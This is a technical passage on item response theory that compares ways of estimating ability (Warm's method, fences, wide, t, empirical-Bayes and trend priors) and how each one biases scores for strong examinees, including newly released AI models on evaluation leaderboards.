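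Above the difficulty of the items, information falls as ability rises, so J is negative and the term pulls the estimate weakly inward. For items of equal difficulty with discrimination 1, Warm's method is equivalent to adding half a correct answer and half a wrong answer to the examinee's test. Ogasawara notes that J. B. S. Haldane and Francis Anscombe derived the same adjustment in 1956 for estimating the log odds of a simple proportion. The term's pull never exceeds half an answer, whereas the normal prior's pull at ability 4 equals four answers.

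One can also describe Warm's estimate as a MAP estimate. *Item-Weighted Likelihood Method for Measuring Growth in Longitudinal Study* explains that, in the one- and two-parameter models, the method multiplies the likelihood by the square root of the test information. This is a Jeffreys prior. Laurencelle and Germain prefer not to call the estimator Bayesian, since it assumes nothing about how ability is distributed. The weighting depends on the items and not on the people who took them before, so a weak calibration group doesn't lower the score through the prior.

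The next table compares average estimates on the 40 items of difficulty 2, allowing for luck in the answers. The middle row shows ML with fences, discussed below.

| Estimator | True ability 3 | True ability 4 | True ability 5 | Perfect paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP, standard normal prior | 2.69 | 3.38 | 3.81 | 4.15 |
| ML with fences at ±3.5 | 2.95 | 3.65 | 4.11 | 4.56 |
| Warm's weighted likelihood | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.97 | 6.39 |

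At ability 4, Warm's method has an RMSE of 0.51, compared with 0.67 for MAP. Ogasawara's simulations of a 20-item test with guessing show a similar reversal closer to the mean. MAP had the lowest RMSE at ability 1 (0.36, against 0.38 for Warm's method and 0.41 for ML), but Warm's method had the lowest at ability 2 (0.41, against 0.45 for MAP and 0.51 for ML). At ability 2, MAP's bias was about 0.35 and Warm's was about 0.07. Ogasawara excluded perfect scores, about 5% of the total at ability 2, so these figures leave out ML's worst cases.

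Ogasawara also asked how many artificial answers would minimise the squared error instead of the bias. For equivalent items, Warm's method corresponds to a total of one, but in theory minimising the squared error takes at least three. In the simulation at ability 2, a total of two gave an RMSE of 0.40, slightly better than one, and three did worse. So even a fairly strong examinee's score can benefit from a little more shrinkage than Warm's term provides, though far less than a standard normal prior imposes.

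Warm's method also works with items that give partial credit. Wang and Wang, in *Precision of Warm's Weighted Likelihood Estimates for a Polytomous Model*, simulated adaptive tests with such items and found that ML and Warm's method had less bias but larger standard errors than EAP and MAP. Warm's method was more accurate than ML on fixed-length tests.

The cancellation requires enough information from the test. On the easier test of 40 items with difficulty 0, Warm's method gives an examinee at 4 an average estimate of 3.71, much closer than MAP's estimate of about 2.45. An examinee at 5 averages only 4.11, and the highest possible estimate, from a perfect paper, is 4.39. Warm's method cannot fully separate these two examinees because their answers are nearly the same.

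### A prior that is flat in the middle

Another approach keeps the prior but changes its shape. Wang, Hanson and Lau (1999), in *Reducing Bias in CAT Trait Estimation*, replaced the normal prior in MAP scoring with a beta distribution. They called the result "essentially unbiased MAP" and compared it with an EAP estimate built on the same idea, as well as with ordinary MAP, ML and Warm's method. (CAT stands for computerized adaptive testing.)

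A beta distribution covers a finite range, and its shape parameters control how flat it is in between. To see why it can remove the bias, take a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2, stretched over abilities from −6 to 6. These values are only an illustration. The height of the prior at θ is proportional to 36 − θ², so the added term in the scoring equation is

g(θ) = −2θ / (36 − θ²)

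The beta prior's pull equals 0.22 of an answer at ability 3 and 0.40 at ability 4. On the 40 items of difficulty 2, Warm's term equals 0.23 and 0.38 at the same abilities. The prior is therefore just strong enough to offset the outward bias of ML, at least on this test.

EAP needs a stronger inward pull than MAP to be unbiased. When the items are easy for the examinee, the likelihood has a long tail toward high abilities, so its mean lies further out than its peak. With a flat prior, the outward bias of EAP is roughly twice that of ML.

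In the simulations, essentially unbiased MAP performed best overall. On fixed-length tests, it significantly reduced bias but slightly increased RMSE. It also performed reasonably well when the test stopped at a fixed posterior variance, and practical constraints on the test had little effect on its bias. Its drawbacks therefore seem smaller than those of dropping the prior entirely.

For an examinee far above the calibration group, though, the range of the beta prior matters as much as its shape. The pull in the illustration rises to 0.91 of an answer at ability 5 and grows without limit as ability approaches 6, so nobody can score above 6. Unlike Warm's term, the prior doesn't adjust when the test maker adds harder items. Much like the grid in EAP scoring, the range has to be wide enough for examinees nobody has tested yet.

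### Fences and a length correction

Some methods leave ordinary scores nearly alone and intervene only at the extremes. Han's maximum likelihood with fences (2016) adds two imaginary items to every paper. The lower fence is a very easy item that every examinee is assumed to answer correctly, and the upper fence is a very hard one that every examinee is assumed to miss. The log likelihood becomes

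log P(lower fence) + log(1 − P(upper fence)) + the log likelihood of the real answers

The fences give every test at least one correct and one wrong answer, so the estimate is always finite. One fence must be easier than every real item and the other harder. *Analyzing the Maximum Likelihood Score Estimation Method with Fences in ca-MST* (Şahin and Boztunç Öztürk, 2019) gives −3.5 and 3.5 as example difficulties and 3 as an example discrimination. With these values, the upper fence's pull is worth 0.03 of an answer at ability 2, 0.55 at ability 3 and 2.5 at ability 4, and it can never exceed 3.

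Şahin and Boztunç Öztürk tested the method on simulated multistage tests, which adapt after each block of items instead of after each item. They used 159 real items from an international mathematics test for eighth graders. One simulated group had normally distributed abilities, and the other had abilities spread evenly from −3 to 3. The RMSEs below are for tests with three blocks of 20 items.

| Group | EAP | ML with fences | ML |
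|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.34 |
| Evenly spread | 0.43 | 0.44 | 2.52 |

Fences raised RMSE by 27% when most examinees were near the mean, but by only 3% when strong and weak examinees were as common as average ones. They also produced less bias than EAP at the extremes. ML's huge errors came mostly from examinees who got every item right or every item wrong, so they don't show how ML performs for examinees with mixed results. Item difficulty averaged 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.53, so hardly any items suited an examinee with an ability of 3.

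All the simulated examinees were inside the fences. An examinee at 4 is outside a fence at 3.5, and in the earlier comparison the estimates for such an examinee averaged 3.65 on the harder test, which is better than MAP but still too low. The RMSE there is 0.45, lower than for Warm's method, because the fence suppresses some of the noise. At ability 5, however, the average estimate is only 4.11, and the added bias outweighs the reduction in noise. Moving the upper fence to 6 would make its pull negligible at 4, but the scorer would know to move it only if they expected an examinee that able.

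Magis, Béland and Raîche (2011), in *A test-length correction to the estimation of extreme proficiency levels*, correct the MAP estimate directly, using a factor that they find by simulation and that depends only on the number of items. The corrected estimate behaves like ML and does better than ordinary MAP at very high and very low abilities. They use the Rasch model, in which all items have the same discrimination.

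A correction based on length alone is easy to apply, but length is a poor guide when the items don't suit the examinee. The two 40-item tests used here would receive the same correction, yet MAP understates an examinee with an ability of 4 by about 0.6 on one and about 1.5 on the other. The method therefore depends on the real test resembling the simulated ones.

### Scores that decide a category

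Many tests sort examinees into categories such as basic, proficient and advanced. Yang, Poggio and Glasnapp (2006), in *Effects of estimation bias on multiple-category classification*, simulated adaptive tests of this kind to compare ML, Warm's method, MAP, EAP and Owen's method. When every test started at 0, the Bayesian methods were more likely to put examinees in a category too close to the middle.

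Under the shrinkage formula, if the top category begins at 2 and the reliability is 0.91, an examinee needs a true ability of 2.2 for the expected score to reach the boundary. Examinees with true abilities between 2 and 2.2 belong in the top category but will usually score below it. If the boundary is at 4, the affected range is 4 to 4.4.

With moderately accurate starting values, however, the Bayesian methods classified examinees slightly more accurately than ML or Warm's method, and EAP was the most accurate of the three. This agrees with Wang and Vispoel's finding about starting values. Some prior knowledge of where an examinee belongs may therefore help more than switching to an unbiased estimator. All five methods needed about the same number of items, 50 or more for abilities between −2 and 2.

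### Measuring change

Shrinkage also reduces the measured change between two occasions when both scores use the same prior. In Laurencelle and Germain's averages, when true ability rises from 2 to 3, the MAP estimate rises by 0.51 on the 11-item test, 0.71 on the 31-item test and 0.87 on the 101-item test. Warm's estimate rises by about 1 on all three.

*Biases and Power for Groups Comparison on Subjective Health Measurements* found a similar distortion in comparisons between two groups. EAP scores based on one common prior misstated the difference by more than 30% in every simulated case where the groups truly differed. Any bias in Warm's method was too small to matter in practice.

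Chalmers and Campbell (2025), in *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index*, studied how to measure change in individuals, such as whether a patient has improved. They simulated questionnaires of 5, 10 and 20 items, with abilities from −2.5 to 3.5 and changes of up to 1.5. When patients truly changed, EAP with a standard normal prior on both occasions was generally more biased than Warm's method. Moving the second prior to match the group's average change could make EAP less biased than Warm's method, and also gave a smaller overall error.

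The moved prior works well for patients who change about as much as their group. With a reliability of 0.8 and a group that changes by 0.5, the estimate is correct on average for someone who also changes by 0.5, but someone who changes by 2 appears to change by only 1.7. Chalmers and Campbell warn that the prior can mask such unusual changes, and suggest computing an estimate without group information for people who seem to differ from the group. Their error figures are averages over the whole ability range, so they don't show which method is best for a very strong examinee.

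Correlations can make the choice of estimator look less important than it is. *Computerized adaptive testing of population psychological distress* compared change scores from shortened adaptive tests with those from the full 30-item questionnaire. At a reliability of 0.75, the correlations were 0.91 for ML, 0.90 for EAP and 0.89 for MAP under one item-selection rule. But uniform shrinkage doesn't change a correlation or a ranking, so these results don't show whether the estimators get the size of the changes right.

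The items matter as much as the estimator. Weiss and Von Minden note that a fixed test can stop suiting examinees as they improve, which distorts its measurement of their growth. In the simulations in *Adaptive measurement of individual change*, conventional tests measured change moderately well only when they discriminated sharply and their difficulty matched the examinee's ability, while adaptive tests did equally well across the whole ability range.

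The worked tests show the same pattern when an examinee's ability rises from 4 to 5. On the 40 items of difficulty 2, Warm's estimate rises by 0.97 and the MAP estimate by 0.43. On the 40 items of difficulty 0, they rise by only 0.40 and about 0.12, so even Warm's estimate misses more than half of the improvement.

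## A school test that widened the prior

A scorer can also keep MAP scoring and widen the prior. *Handling Extreme Scores in Vertically Scaled Fixed-Length Computerized Adaptive Tests* (2022), published in the journal *Measurement*, tested this on a school test for kindergarten to grade 12, using both a simulation and data from the live test. The items follow the Rasch model, and every grade shares one ability scale.

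The study compared ways to score a pupil who answers every item correctly or every item wrongly, since ML gives no finite estimate in either case. The options were MAP estimates under several priors, methods based on ML, and assigning a constant. A good score for a perfect paper had to be finite, higher than the difficulties of the items on it, and higher than the ML estimate of a pupil who missed one item. For an all-wrong paper, the same conditions applied in the other direction. The ML-based methods, the constants, and MAP estimates with prior standard deviations of 4 and above met these conditions.

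A short calculation suggests why the prior had to be so wide. Under the Rasch model, the ML estimate for a paper with one miss is the ability at which the expected number of correct answers is one short of perfect. A perfect paper therefore has a surplus of exactly one answer there. The MAP estimate for the perfect paper is higher than that point only if the prior's pull there is worth less than one answer, that is, if

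(one-miss ML estimate − μ) / σ² < 1

A prior with a standard deviation of 1 meets this condition only up to 1 unit from its mean. Standard deviations of 2, 3 and 4 extend the limit to 4, 9 and 16 units. Whether 9 units is enough depends on the length of the scale.

### One scale for thirteen grades

MAP Growth, from the US testing organisation NWEA, is also an adaptive Rasch test with one scale for all grades (the name is unrelated to the MAP estimate). Ten points on the scale equal one unit of ability. In NWEA's *2025 Norms quick reference* (2025), the average mathematics score in the fall rises from 141 in kindergarten to 228 in grade 12, and the standard deviation within a grade is between 12 and 21 points.

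If all thirteen grades count equally, these figures imply an overall mean of about 201 and a standard deviation of about 32 points, or 3.2 units. A prior with a standard deviation of 4 is therefore only a little wider than the real spread of pupils on such a scale. A standard normal prior centred on 201 would place the average kindergartner six standard deviations below the mean.

NWEA's *MAP Growth Technical Report for 2024–2025* (2026) lists standard errors of about 3.3 points in mathematics, which implies a reliability of 0.90 under a standard normal prior. Hu, Chien and Meyer (2021), in *Comparability of MAP Growth Tests Administered through Different Technology and Psychometric Infrastructure*, simulated pupils with abilities from −7.9 to 5.5. A standard normal prior would lower the score of the strongest, at 255 points, by about 5 points, which is more than the 4 points that the norms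 give as typical growth in grade 9 mathematics between fall and spring. With a prior standard deviation of 4, the loss would be under half a point.

Even a prior standard deviation of 3 could be too small for the weakest pupils. A pupil who gets one item right out of 40 items of difficulty −8 has an ML estimate of −11.7. A pupil who gets all 40 wrong should score lower, but if the prior's mean is 0, that happens only when its standard deviation exceeds 3.4.

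A separate prior for each grade could be narrower, but then the same answers would earn different scores in different grades.

Whether a standard deviation is wide or narrow depends on the length of the scale, which depends partly on how its makers link the grades. *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* examined this with data from another school mathematics test, i-Ready Diagnostic, in grades 3 to 7. Differences between grade averages looked much larger when the linking items came from the upper of two grades than when they came from the lower. A standard deviation of 4 would therefore cover more grades on a scale linked with items from the lower grade.

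### What a wider prior does for a strong examinee

The table shows how the prior's width affects MAP scores on the two 40-item tests from the first section. Each score assumes the examinee answered the expected number of items correctly.

| Prior standard deviation | Difficulty 2, true ability 4 | Difficulty 2, true ability 5 | Difficulty 0, true ability 4 | Difficulty 0, true ability 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
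| 1 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 2.45 | 2.57 |
| 2 | 3.79 | 4.50 | 3.23 | 3.52 |
| 4 | 3.94 | 4.84 | 3.71 | 4.30 |

On the harder test, a prior with a standard deviation of 2 removes about two thirds of the loss at ability 4, and one with a standard deviation of 4 removes about nine tenths. A wider prior also makes progress more visible, since a rise in true ability from 4 to 5 raises the score by 0.43 under the narrowest prior and by 0.90 under the widest.

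No actual paper on the easier test produces the score of 3.71, so that score is less reassuring than it looks. An examinee at 4 has a 48% chance of a perfect paper, which scores 4.87 under the widest prior, and a 35% chance of missing one item, which scores 3.46. The average over all papers is close to 4 only because scores that are too high offset scores that are too low. The typical error (RMSE) is 0.85, which is still much smaller than the 1.55 under a standard normal prior.

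### What the width costs

A wide prior loses most of the benefit of shrinkage for ordinary examinees. On a test with 4 units of information, an examinee at the mean has an RMSE of 0.40 under a standard normal prior, 0.47 when the prior's standard deviation is 2, 0.49 when it is 4, and 0.50 with no prior. For an examinee at ability 4, the RMSEs under the same three priors are 0.89, 0.53 and 0.50. On this test, a standard deviation of 2 therefore reduces the strong examinee's error almost as much as a standard deviation of 4.

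As the prior widens without limit, it becomes flat and the MAP estimate becomes the ML estimate, with all its drawbacks. Wang and Vispoel also found that ML estimates tracked true ability less closely than Bayesian estimates did.

A wide prior also makes the early item choices of an adaptive test unstable. Suppose the first item has difficulty 0 and the examinee answers it correctly. The MAP estimate rises to 0.40 under a standard normal prior, to 1.04 if the standard deviation is 2 and to 1.97 if it is 4. In the last case, the program would next choose an item that an average examinee answers correctly only 12% of the time. A wrong answer there would lower the estimate to 0.85 but add little information about the examinee's ability.

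MAP Growth avoids this by using one estimate to choose items and another to report scores. NWEA starts each pupil at a value based on past performance, or on grade and subject if there is no earlier score. According to Hu and colleagues, the first item is half a unit easier than that value. NWEA then updates the estimate during the test with Owen's Bayesian method, so strong pupils see suitable items early. It calculates the final score using maximum likelihood with fences.

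Near-perfect papers are where the choice of width matters most. These are the MAP scores for the 40 items of difficulty 2:

| Prior standard deviation | One miss | Perfect paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.96 | 4.15 |
| 2 | 4.84 | 5.36 |
| 4 | 5.37 | 6.57 |
| 8 | 5.58 | 7.79 |

As the prior widens, the score for a paper with one miss approaches the ML estimate of 5.66, but the score for a perfect paper keeps rising by about 1.2 each time the width doubles. By choosing the width, the scorer in effect chooses the score for a perfect paper. One careless slip lowers the score by 0.2 units under the narrowest prior in the table and by 2.2 under the widest.

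A wide prior can also push perfect and all-wrong papers to very different distances from the items' difficulty. With 40 items of difficulty −6, suitable for a young child, and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 4, an all-wrong paper scores −10.1, about 4 units below the items, while a perfect paper scores 0.75, nearly 7 units above them. The perfect paper lands farther away because the prior's mean is well above the items' difficulty, so the prior pulls the score upward. A real adaptive test would have moved a child who kept answering correctly to harder items, so the gap would be smaller. Still, the 2022 study found that, for some methods, the distance from its comparison values differed between perfect and all-wrong papers and across grades.

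Other conventions for perfect papers are just as arbitrary. NWEA puts the upper fence 3.8 units above the hardest item the pupil answered. Hu and colleagues compared two versions of the MAP Growth software with different default fences, one with difficulty 3.8 and discrimination 1, the other with difficulty 3 and discrimination 2. If both difficulties are measured from the hardest item, a perfect paper on the 40 items of difficulty 2 scores 6.19 with the first fence and 5.36 with the second. The Rasch program Winsteps instead subtracts a fraction of a point from a perfect score, by default 0.3, which gives 6.89 for the same paper. The manual page for this setting, *EXTRSCORE= extreme score adjustment for extreme measures = 0.3*, advises raising the fraction by 0.1 if the extreme scores look too far out.

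*Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* calls most of the difference between such approaches "hair-splitting" and recommends one that gives reasonable values and is easy to explain. That is sensible advice for a school, where a teacher could see from any of these scores that the child needs harder work. But a difference of 1.5 units matters when the aim is to measure how far the best examinee has moved.

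### Priors with heavier tails

A wide normal prior weakens the pull on everyone. A scorer who wants to keep a strong pull on ordinary examinees and relax it only for outliers can use Student's t distribution as the prior instead. It has a single central peak like the normal distribution, but its heavier tails give extreme abilities more probability. The smaller its degrees of freedom, ν, the heavier the tails.

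The prior's pull is the slope of its logarithm. For priors centred on 0, the slopes are

normal: −θ/σ²

Student's t with scale s: −(ν + 1)θ / (νs² + θ²)

Unlike a normal prior's pull, a t prior's pull stops growing at a distance of s√ν and then shrinks toward zero. With three degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, the pull is −4θ/(3 + θ²). The next table gives the pull's strength as a number of correct answers, for items with discrimination 1.

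| Ability estimate | Normal, standard deviation 1 | Normal, standard deviation 4 | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.13 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

At an estimate of 1, the t prior pulls toward the mean exactly as strongly as the standard normal prior does, and at 8 it pulls slightly less than the wide normal prior.

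On the 40 items of difficulty 2, an examinee with a true ability of 4 gets a MAP score of 3.81 under the t prior and 3.37 under the standard normal. An examinee at 5 gets 4.64 under the t prior, so the measured gain is 0.84 instead of the standard normal's 0.43. If harder items keep the information at 4 units, the shortfall under the t prior shrinks as ability rises. ML estimates of 4 and 8 become 3.78 and 7.88 under the t prior, compared with 3.2 and 6.4 under the standard normal. On the 40 items of difficulty 0, however, the t prior gives a score of only 3.11 at a true ability of 4.

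The t prior also makes the reported standard error more realistic. At an estimate of 3.81, it subtracts 0.15 units of information, whereas a standard normal prior would add one unit, making the standard error smaller.

The t prior gives scores that are too high to examinees who look exceptional through luck. For members of a standard normal population, the right score in the last example was 3.2, so 3.78 is too high by almost 0.6. The t prior is the better choice only if true outliers are more common than the normal distribution implies, or if the examinee may come from another population. The scorer also has to choose its scale and degrees of freedom.

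There is little evidence on t priors in IRT. *Gibbs-Slice Sampling Algorithm for Estimating the Four-Parameter Logistic Model* simulated a model that allows for guessing and careless slips, and compared normal priors with t and Cauchy priors (a Cauchy distribution is a t distribution with one degree of freedom). The mean squared error of the ability estimates stayed between 0.27 and 0.30, but that is an average over all examinees.

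*Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (2026) simulated groups whose abilities follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, on tests of 20 and 50 items. It tested how well different methods recover the item parameters and the group's abilities, which is a different problem from scoring a newcomer. Practical guidance tends to favor the normal distribution. *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan* (2019), a software guide, allows t priors for item parameters but calls the normal a good default. Its example uses a standard deviation of 3, which it describes as weakly informative on the logistic scale.

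*Breakdown-Resistant Hierarchical Bayesian Calibration for Multi-Center Clinical Trials* (2026) provides a more direct test. It compared three priors for how much each trial centre's results are shifted. Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, was 30.6% with a normal prior, 91.7% with a t prior with three degrees of freedom, and 97.2% with a Laplace prior, whose pull has the same strength at every distance. Although the test involved trial centres rather than examinees, it illustrates how badly a normal prior can fail when some cases lie far from the rest.

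## Fitting the prior to the examinee's own group

The methods described so far fix the prior's mean and width in advance. Empirical Bayes estimates both from the respondents' answers, then uses the fitted prior to score each respondent. This works well when a whole group is stronger than the calibration population, but it helps much less, and can even make the shrinkage worse, when a single newcomer is stronger than everyone else.

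### Estimating the mean and the spread

Suppose the item parameters are already known. ML estimates vary between respondents because abilities differ and because the answers are noisy. If the test has the same information I for everyone, noise adds 1/I to the variance of the estimates, so

prior mean = average of the ML estimates

prior variance = variance of the ML estimates − 1/I

(On short tests, programs usually look directly for the mean and variance that make the whole group's answers most probable.)

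For example, a class of gifted pupils takes a test with 4 units of information, and their ML estimates have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1.25. The fitted prior has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A pupil with an ML estimate of 3 scores 2.8 under this prior instead of 2.4 under a standard normal prior, and the class average rises from 1.6 to 2.

Hierarchical Bayes also puts a prior on the mean and variance. It averages over all plausible pairs of values instead of using only the best-fitting pair, so the scores' standard errors reflect the uncertainty about the prior. With thousands of respondents, the two methods give almost the same scores.

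If the program calibrates the items in the same run and nothing else anchors the scale, neither method can estimate the mean and spread, because those two values define the scale's zero and unit.

The prior's shape should also fit the group. In *Sensitivity of Marginal Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Item and Ability Parameters*, Seong simulated a 45-item test with a two-parameter model. The groups had normal or skewed ability distributions, and each was scored by EAP with the matching prior and with priors of the wrong shape. All the distributions had mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The RMSE of the ability estimates averaged 0.294 with the matching prior and 0.338 with the mismatched priors. On a test this precise, a normal prior with the right width but a mean two standard deviations too low would have raised the RMSE by about as much. Using 1,000 examinees instead of 100 made the item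 parameter estimates more accurate but not the ability estimates, since each examinee still answered only 45 items.

With enough respondents, the data can determine the prior's shape too. *Discrete Sequential Barycenter Arrays* (2025) fitted a flexible prior to a national test of fourth graders. This mainly affected pupils at the extremes, whose scores shrank less, and left the conclusions about item difficulties much the same.

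### A newcomer who is not a random draw

Both methods assume that the respondents are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any answers, the scorer has no reason to expect one respondent to do better than another. Pupils drawn at random from one school year roughly meet this condition, but a newly released AI model usually doesn't, because its developers built it to outperform earlier models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* cautions that the population of language models keeps evolving and that nobody selects its members at random, so calibrating on more of them doesn't identify the population's ability distribution.

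A prior fitted to weaker respondents has too low a mean for a stronger newcomer, and often too small a spread. In the first section's example, halving the prior's standard deviation lowered a strong examinee's score from 3.2 to 2.0. Fitting the prior to a group of older models with similar abilities can lower a newcomer's score in the same way, even though the fitted prior is better for the older models.

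Including the newcomer when fitting the prior helps if the group is small. For example, if the prior fitted to 12 older models is standard normal, a newcomer with an ML estimate of 4 gets a score of 3.2. Refitting with all 13 models raises the prior's standard deviation to 1.46 and the newcomer's score to 3.6. With 999 older respondents instead of 12, refitting would raise the score only to 3.21.

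The refit also changes the older models' scores. A model with an ML estimate of 1 would rise from 0.80 to 0.93 without answering any new questions, which is awkward for a public leaderboard.

### When there are only a few respondents

AI evaluations often have far fewer respondents than human tests. The next table shows how much a fitted prior would vary from sample to sample if the true population were standard normal and the test had 4 units of information. The last column gives the expected score of a newcomer with a true ability of 4 if the prior's mean is held at 0.

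| Respondents | Standard error of the fitted mean | Fitted standard deviation (95% of samples) | Newcomer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.31 | 0.46 to 1.48 | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.82 to 1.17 | 2.9 to 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.94 to 1.05 | 3.1 to 3.3 |

With 13 respondents, the newcomer's score depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Asking each model the same questions many times reduces the noise in its answers but, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* points out, doesn't add respondents.

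A real evaluation of this size shows further difficulties. Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGameEval*, tested 13 AI models on 84 tasks in the editor of the game platform Roblox, with 16 attempts at each task. They fitted a hierarchical two-parameter model in which each model's ability has a part shared with its family (Claude, Gemini, GPT or GLM) and a part of its own:

θ = √w × family part + √(1 − w) × own part

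Both parts have standard normal priors, so the total variance is 1 whatever the value of w. The analysis keeps the usual scale and estimates only how the variance is split between the two parts.

About 79% of the variance in the fitted abilities was between families. This share was still 76% when Turkel and colleagues left the family level out of the statistical model, but it fell to 25% when they shuffled the family labels. The 13 models are therefore far from exchangeable. With this much variance between families, the standard error of a fitted population mean would be about 0.5, roughly what five unrelated models would give, instead of the 0.31 in the table.

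Six of the tasks were never solved by any model, so their difficulty estimates came almost entirely from the prior. Turkel and colleagues put them at about 2.3 under their original priors for the item parameters and at about 11.8 under much wider ones. The difficulty ranking hardly changed, so the analysis relies on rankings rather than distances. But a future model that solved one of these tasks half the time would have an ability of about 2.3 on one scale and 11.8 on the other, even though the prior variance of ability is the same on both.

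### Pupils who are expected to improve

Successive AI models are much like a pupil who takes a test every year. The pupil's earlier results help us estimate their present ability, but we expect that ability to have risen. Fujimori built a prior for this situation in *Ability Parameter Estimation Utilizing Asymmetric Prior Distribution*.

The obvious prior for the second test is a normal distribution centred on the first score, with the first test's standard error as its standard deviation. If both tests are equally precise, using this prior averages the two results, so a pupil who has gained 0.5 appears to have gained about 0.25. Lengthening both tests doesn't help, because the prior becomes more precise at the same rate as the second test.

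One could raise the prior's mean by the average yearly gain. Fujimori rejects this as unfair to pupils who improve faster than average and too generous to those who improve more slowly. (Chalmers and Campbell's warning that a moved prior can hide unusual changes is much the same objection.) Fujimori instead keeps the peak at the first score and makes the prior wider on the upper side, in three steps:

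1. Draw the left half of a normal curve centred on the first score, with the first test's standard error as its standard deviation.
2. Draw the right half of another normal curve with the same centre and twice the standard deviation.
3. Replace the two halves with the closest lognormal distribution, a skewed distribution with a long upper tail, and shift it so that its peak is at the first score.

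Fujimori tried this on 3,000 simulated pupils with normally distributed abilities, who took two tests of 20 or 40 items. Between the tests, every pupil gained 0.25 or 0.5, which Fujimori equates with about a year of school mathematics. The second test's items were harder by the same amount. With 20 items and a true gain of 0.5, the results were:

| Prior for the second test | Average measured gain | Mean squared error |
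|---|---|---|
| Normal | about 0.2 | 0.170 |
| Lognormal | 0.345 | 0.131 |

When the true gain was 0.25, the estimated gain was about 0.1 under the normal prior and nearly 0.2 under the lognormal prior. In a second simulation, where all pupils started at exactly 0, the average score under the normal prior was even further from the truth with 40 items than with 20, which fits the averaging argument above.

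The lognormal prior was more accurate at every ability level except among pupils who started below −1.5. Fujimori had scored the first test with a standard normal prior, so the weakest pupils started with scores that were too high, and the new prior raised them further. The strongest pupils' first scores were too low, and the lognormal prior made up only part of the difference, so a strong examinee's first score needs attention before it becomes the centre of the next prior.

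The prior's long upper tail matters most for large gains. In one of Fujimori's examples, the left half of the prior has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the right half has a standard deviation of 1. The resulting lognormal never pulls a rising score down with more than the strength of about 1.5 correct answers on items with discrimination 1, and the pull weakens beyond a gain of about 2.6. At that gain, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 would pull with the strength of ten such answers.

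An asymmetric prior makes an examinee who has not changed appear to improve on average, because it shrinks apparent losses more than apparent gains. The average apparent gain is 0.06 if one approximates the prior by the two half-normal curves and both tests have 8 units of information. The lognormal also rules out any ability below a fixed limit, which in the example is 1.5 units below the first score. This is reasonable for a child learning arithmetic, but riskier for a new version of an AI model, which can be worse than its predecessor at some tasks.

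### Group means and equal answers

A prior can also depend on facts about the examinee other than earlier scores. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US survey of school achievement, does this on a large scale. According to *Creation of Plausible Values*, from the federal National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), NAEP combines an IRT model with a latent regression, which predicts ability from background variables such as the student's group. The prediction is the mean of the student's prior.

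The fairness objection is that equal answers then lead to unequal scores. Suppose two groups have average abilities of 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the test provides one unit of information. Two students, one from each group, give the same answers, and their ML estimate is 0.5. With a separate prior mean for each group, the student from the weaker group scores 0.25 and the other scores 0.75. If the groups were defined by race, a Black student in the US would typically score lower than a white student with identical answers. This is hard to defend when the test is used to make decisions about students.

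But NAEP doesn't report scores for individual students. NCES notes that students answer too few items for reliable individual scores, since the survey's purpose is to describe groups. Leaving out the group would be a mistake for that purpose, because a single prior fitted to both groups in the example would shrink the measured gap between them from 1 to 0.56. The group-specific prior recovers the full gap on average.

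NAEP also uses plausible values, which are random draws from each student's posterior, instead of posterior means. In the example, the posterior means within a group would have only half the variance of the true abilities, while the draws would have the right variance.

This defence covers only the variables in the regression. NCES's *Procedures for Estimating Group Scale Score Statistics and Their Standard Errors* warns of potential bias when someone later analyses the results by a variable the model left out.

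The reply doesn't work for AI leaderboards, because they score individual models. Suppose the prior is based on model family, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.2. On a test with 4 units of information, a new member of the family with a true ability of 1.2 gets an expected score of 1.09, which is more accurate than the 0.96 it would get under a standard normal prior. But a new member with an ability of 3 gets 1.89, compared with 2.4 under the standard normal prior. The family mean is closer than 0 to this model's ability, but the narrower prior pulls the score toward its mean so much more strongly that the estimate is worse.

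Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, raises a similar problem. Suppose the prior's mean rises by 1 for each tenfold increase in compute, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around that line. Two models give the same answers, with an ML estimate of 3, but the second used a tenth of the compute. If the prior mean is 3 for the first model and 2 for the second, they score 3.0 and 2.5. The scores then show only half of the second model's gain in efficiency, and a study that used them to estimate how compute affects ability would partly reproduce the relationship assumed in the prior.

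### A trend in the prior

Release date is the most tempting variable for AI, because a prior whose mean rises over time removes the average bias against new models. Suppose models were released evenly over three years while their average ability rose steadily from 0 to 3, with individual models scattered around that trend with a standard deviation of 0.3. A new model is then released at year 4 and takes a test with 4 units of information.

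The prior fitted without dates has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.92. With a linear trend, the prior for the new model has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The table gives the expected scores for three possible true abilities.

| True ability of the new model | ML | Fitted prior without dates | Prior with a trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (no progress since year 3) | 3.00 | 2.66 | 3.74 |
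| 4 (progress as before) | 4.00 | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| 5 (twice the usual progress) | 5.00 | 4.20 | 4.26 |

The trend prior gives the right score if progress continues as before. If progress has stopped, the score still rises by about three quarters of the usual yearly gain, all of it from the prior. The prior also hides most of an unusually large gain. A plot of these scores against release date would show steady progress in all three cases, partly because the prior has that trend built in.

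A more precise test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The model that made no progress would score 3.31 with a standard error of 0.2, compared with 3.92 with a standard error of 1. The newest models are the most likely to exhaust a test's hard items, so the assumed trend tends to have the most influence on the scores people most want to know.

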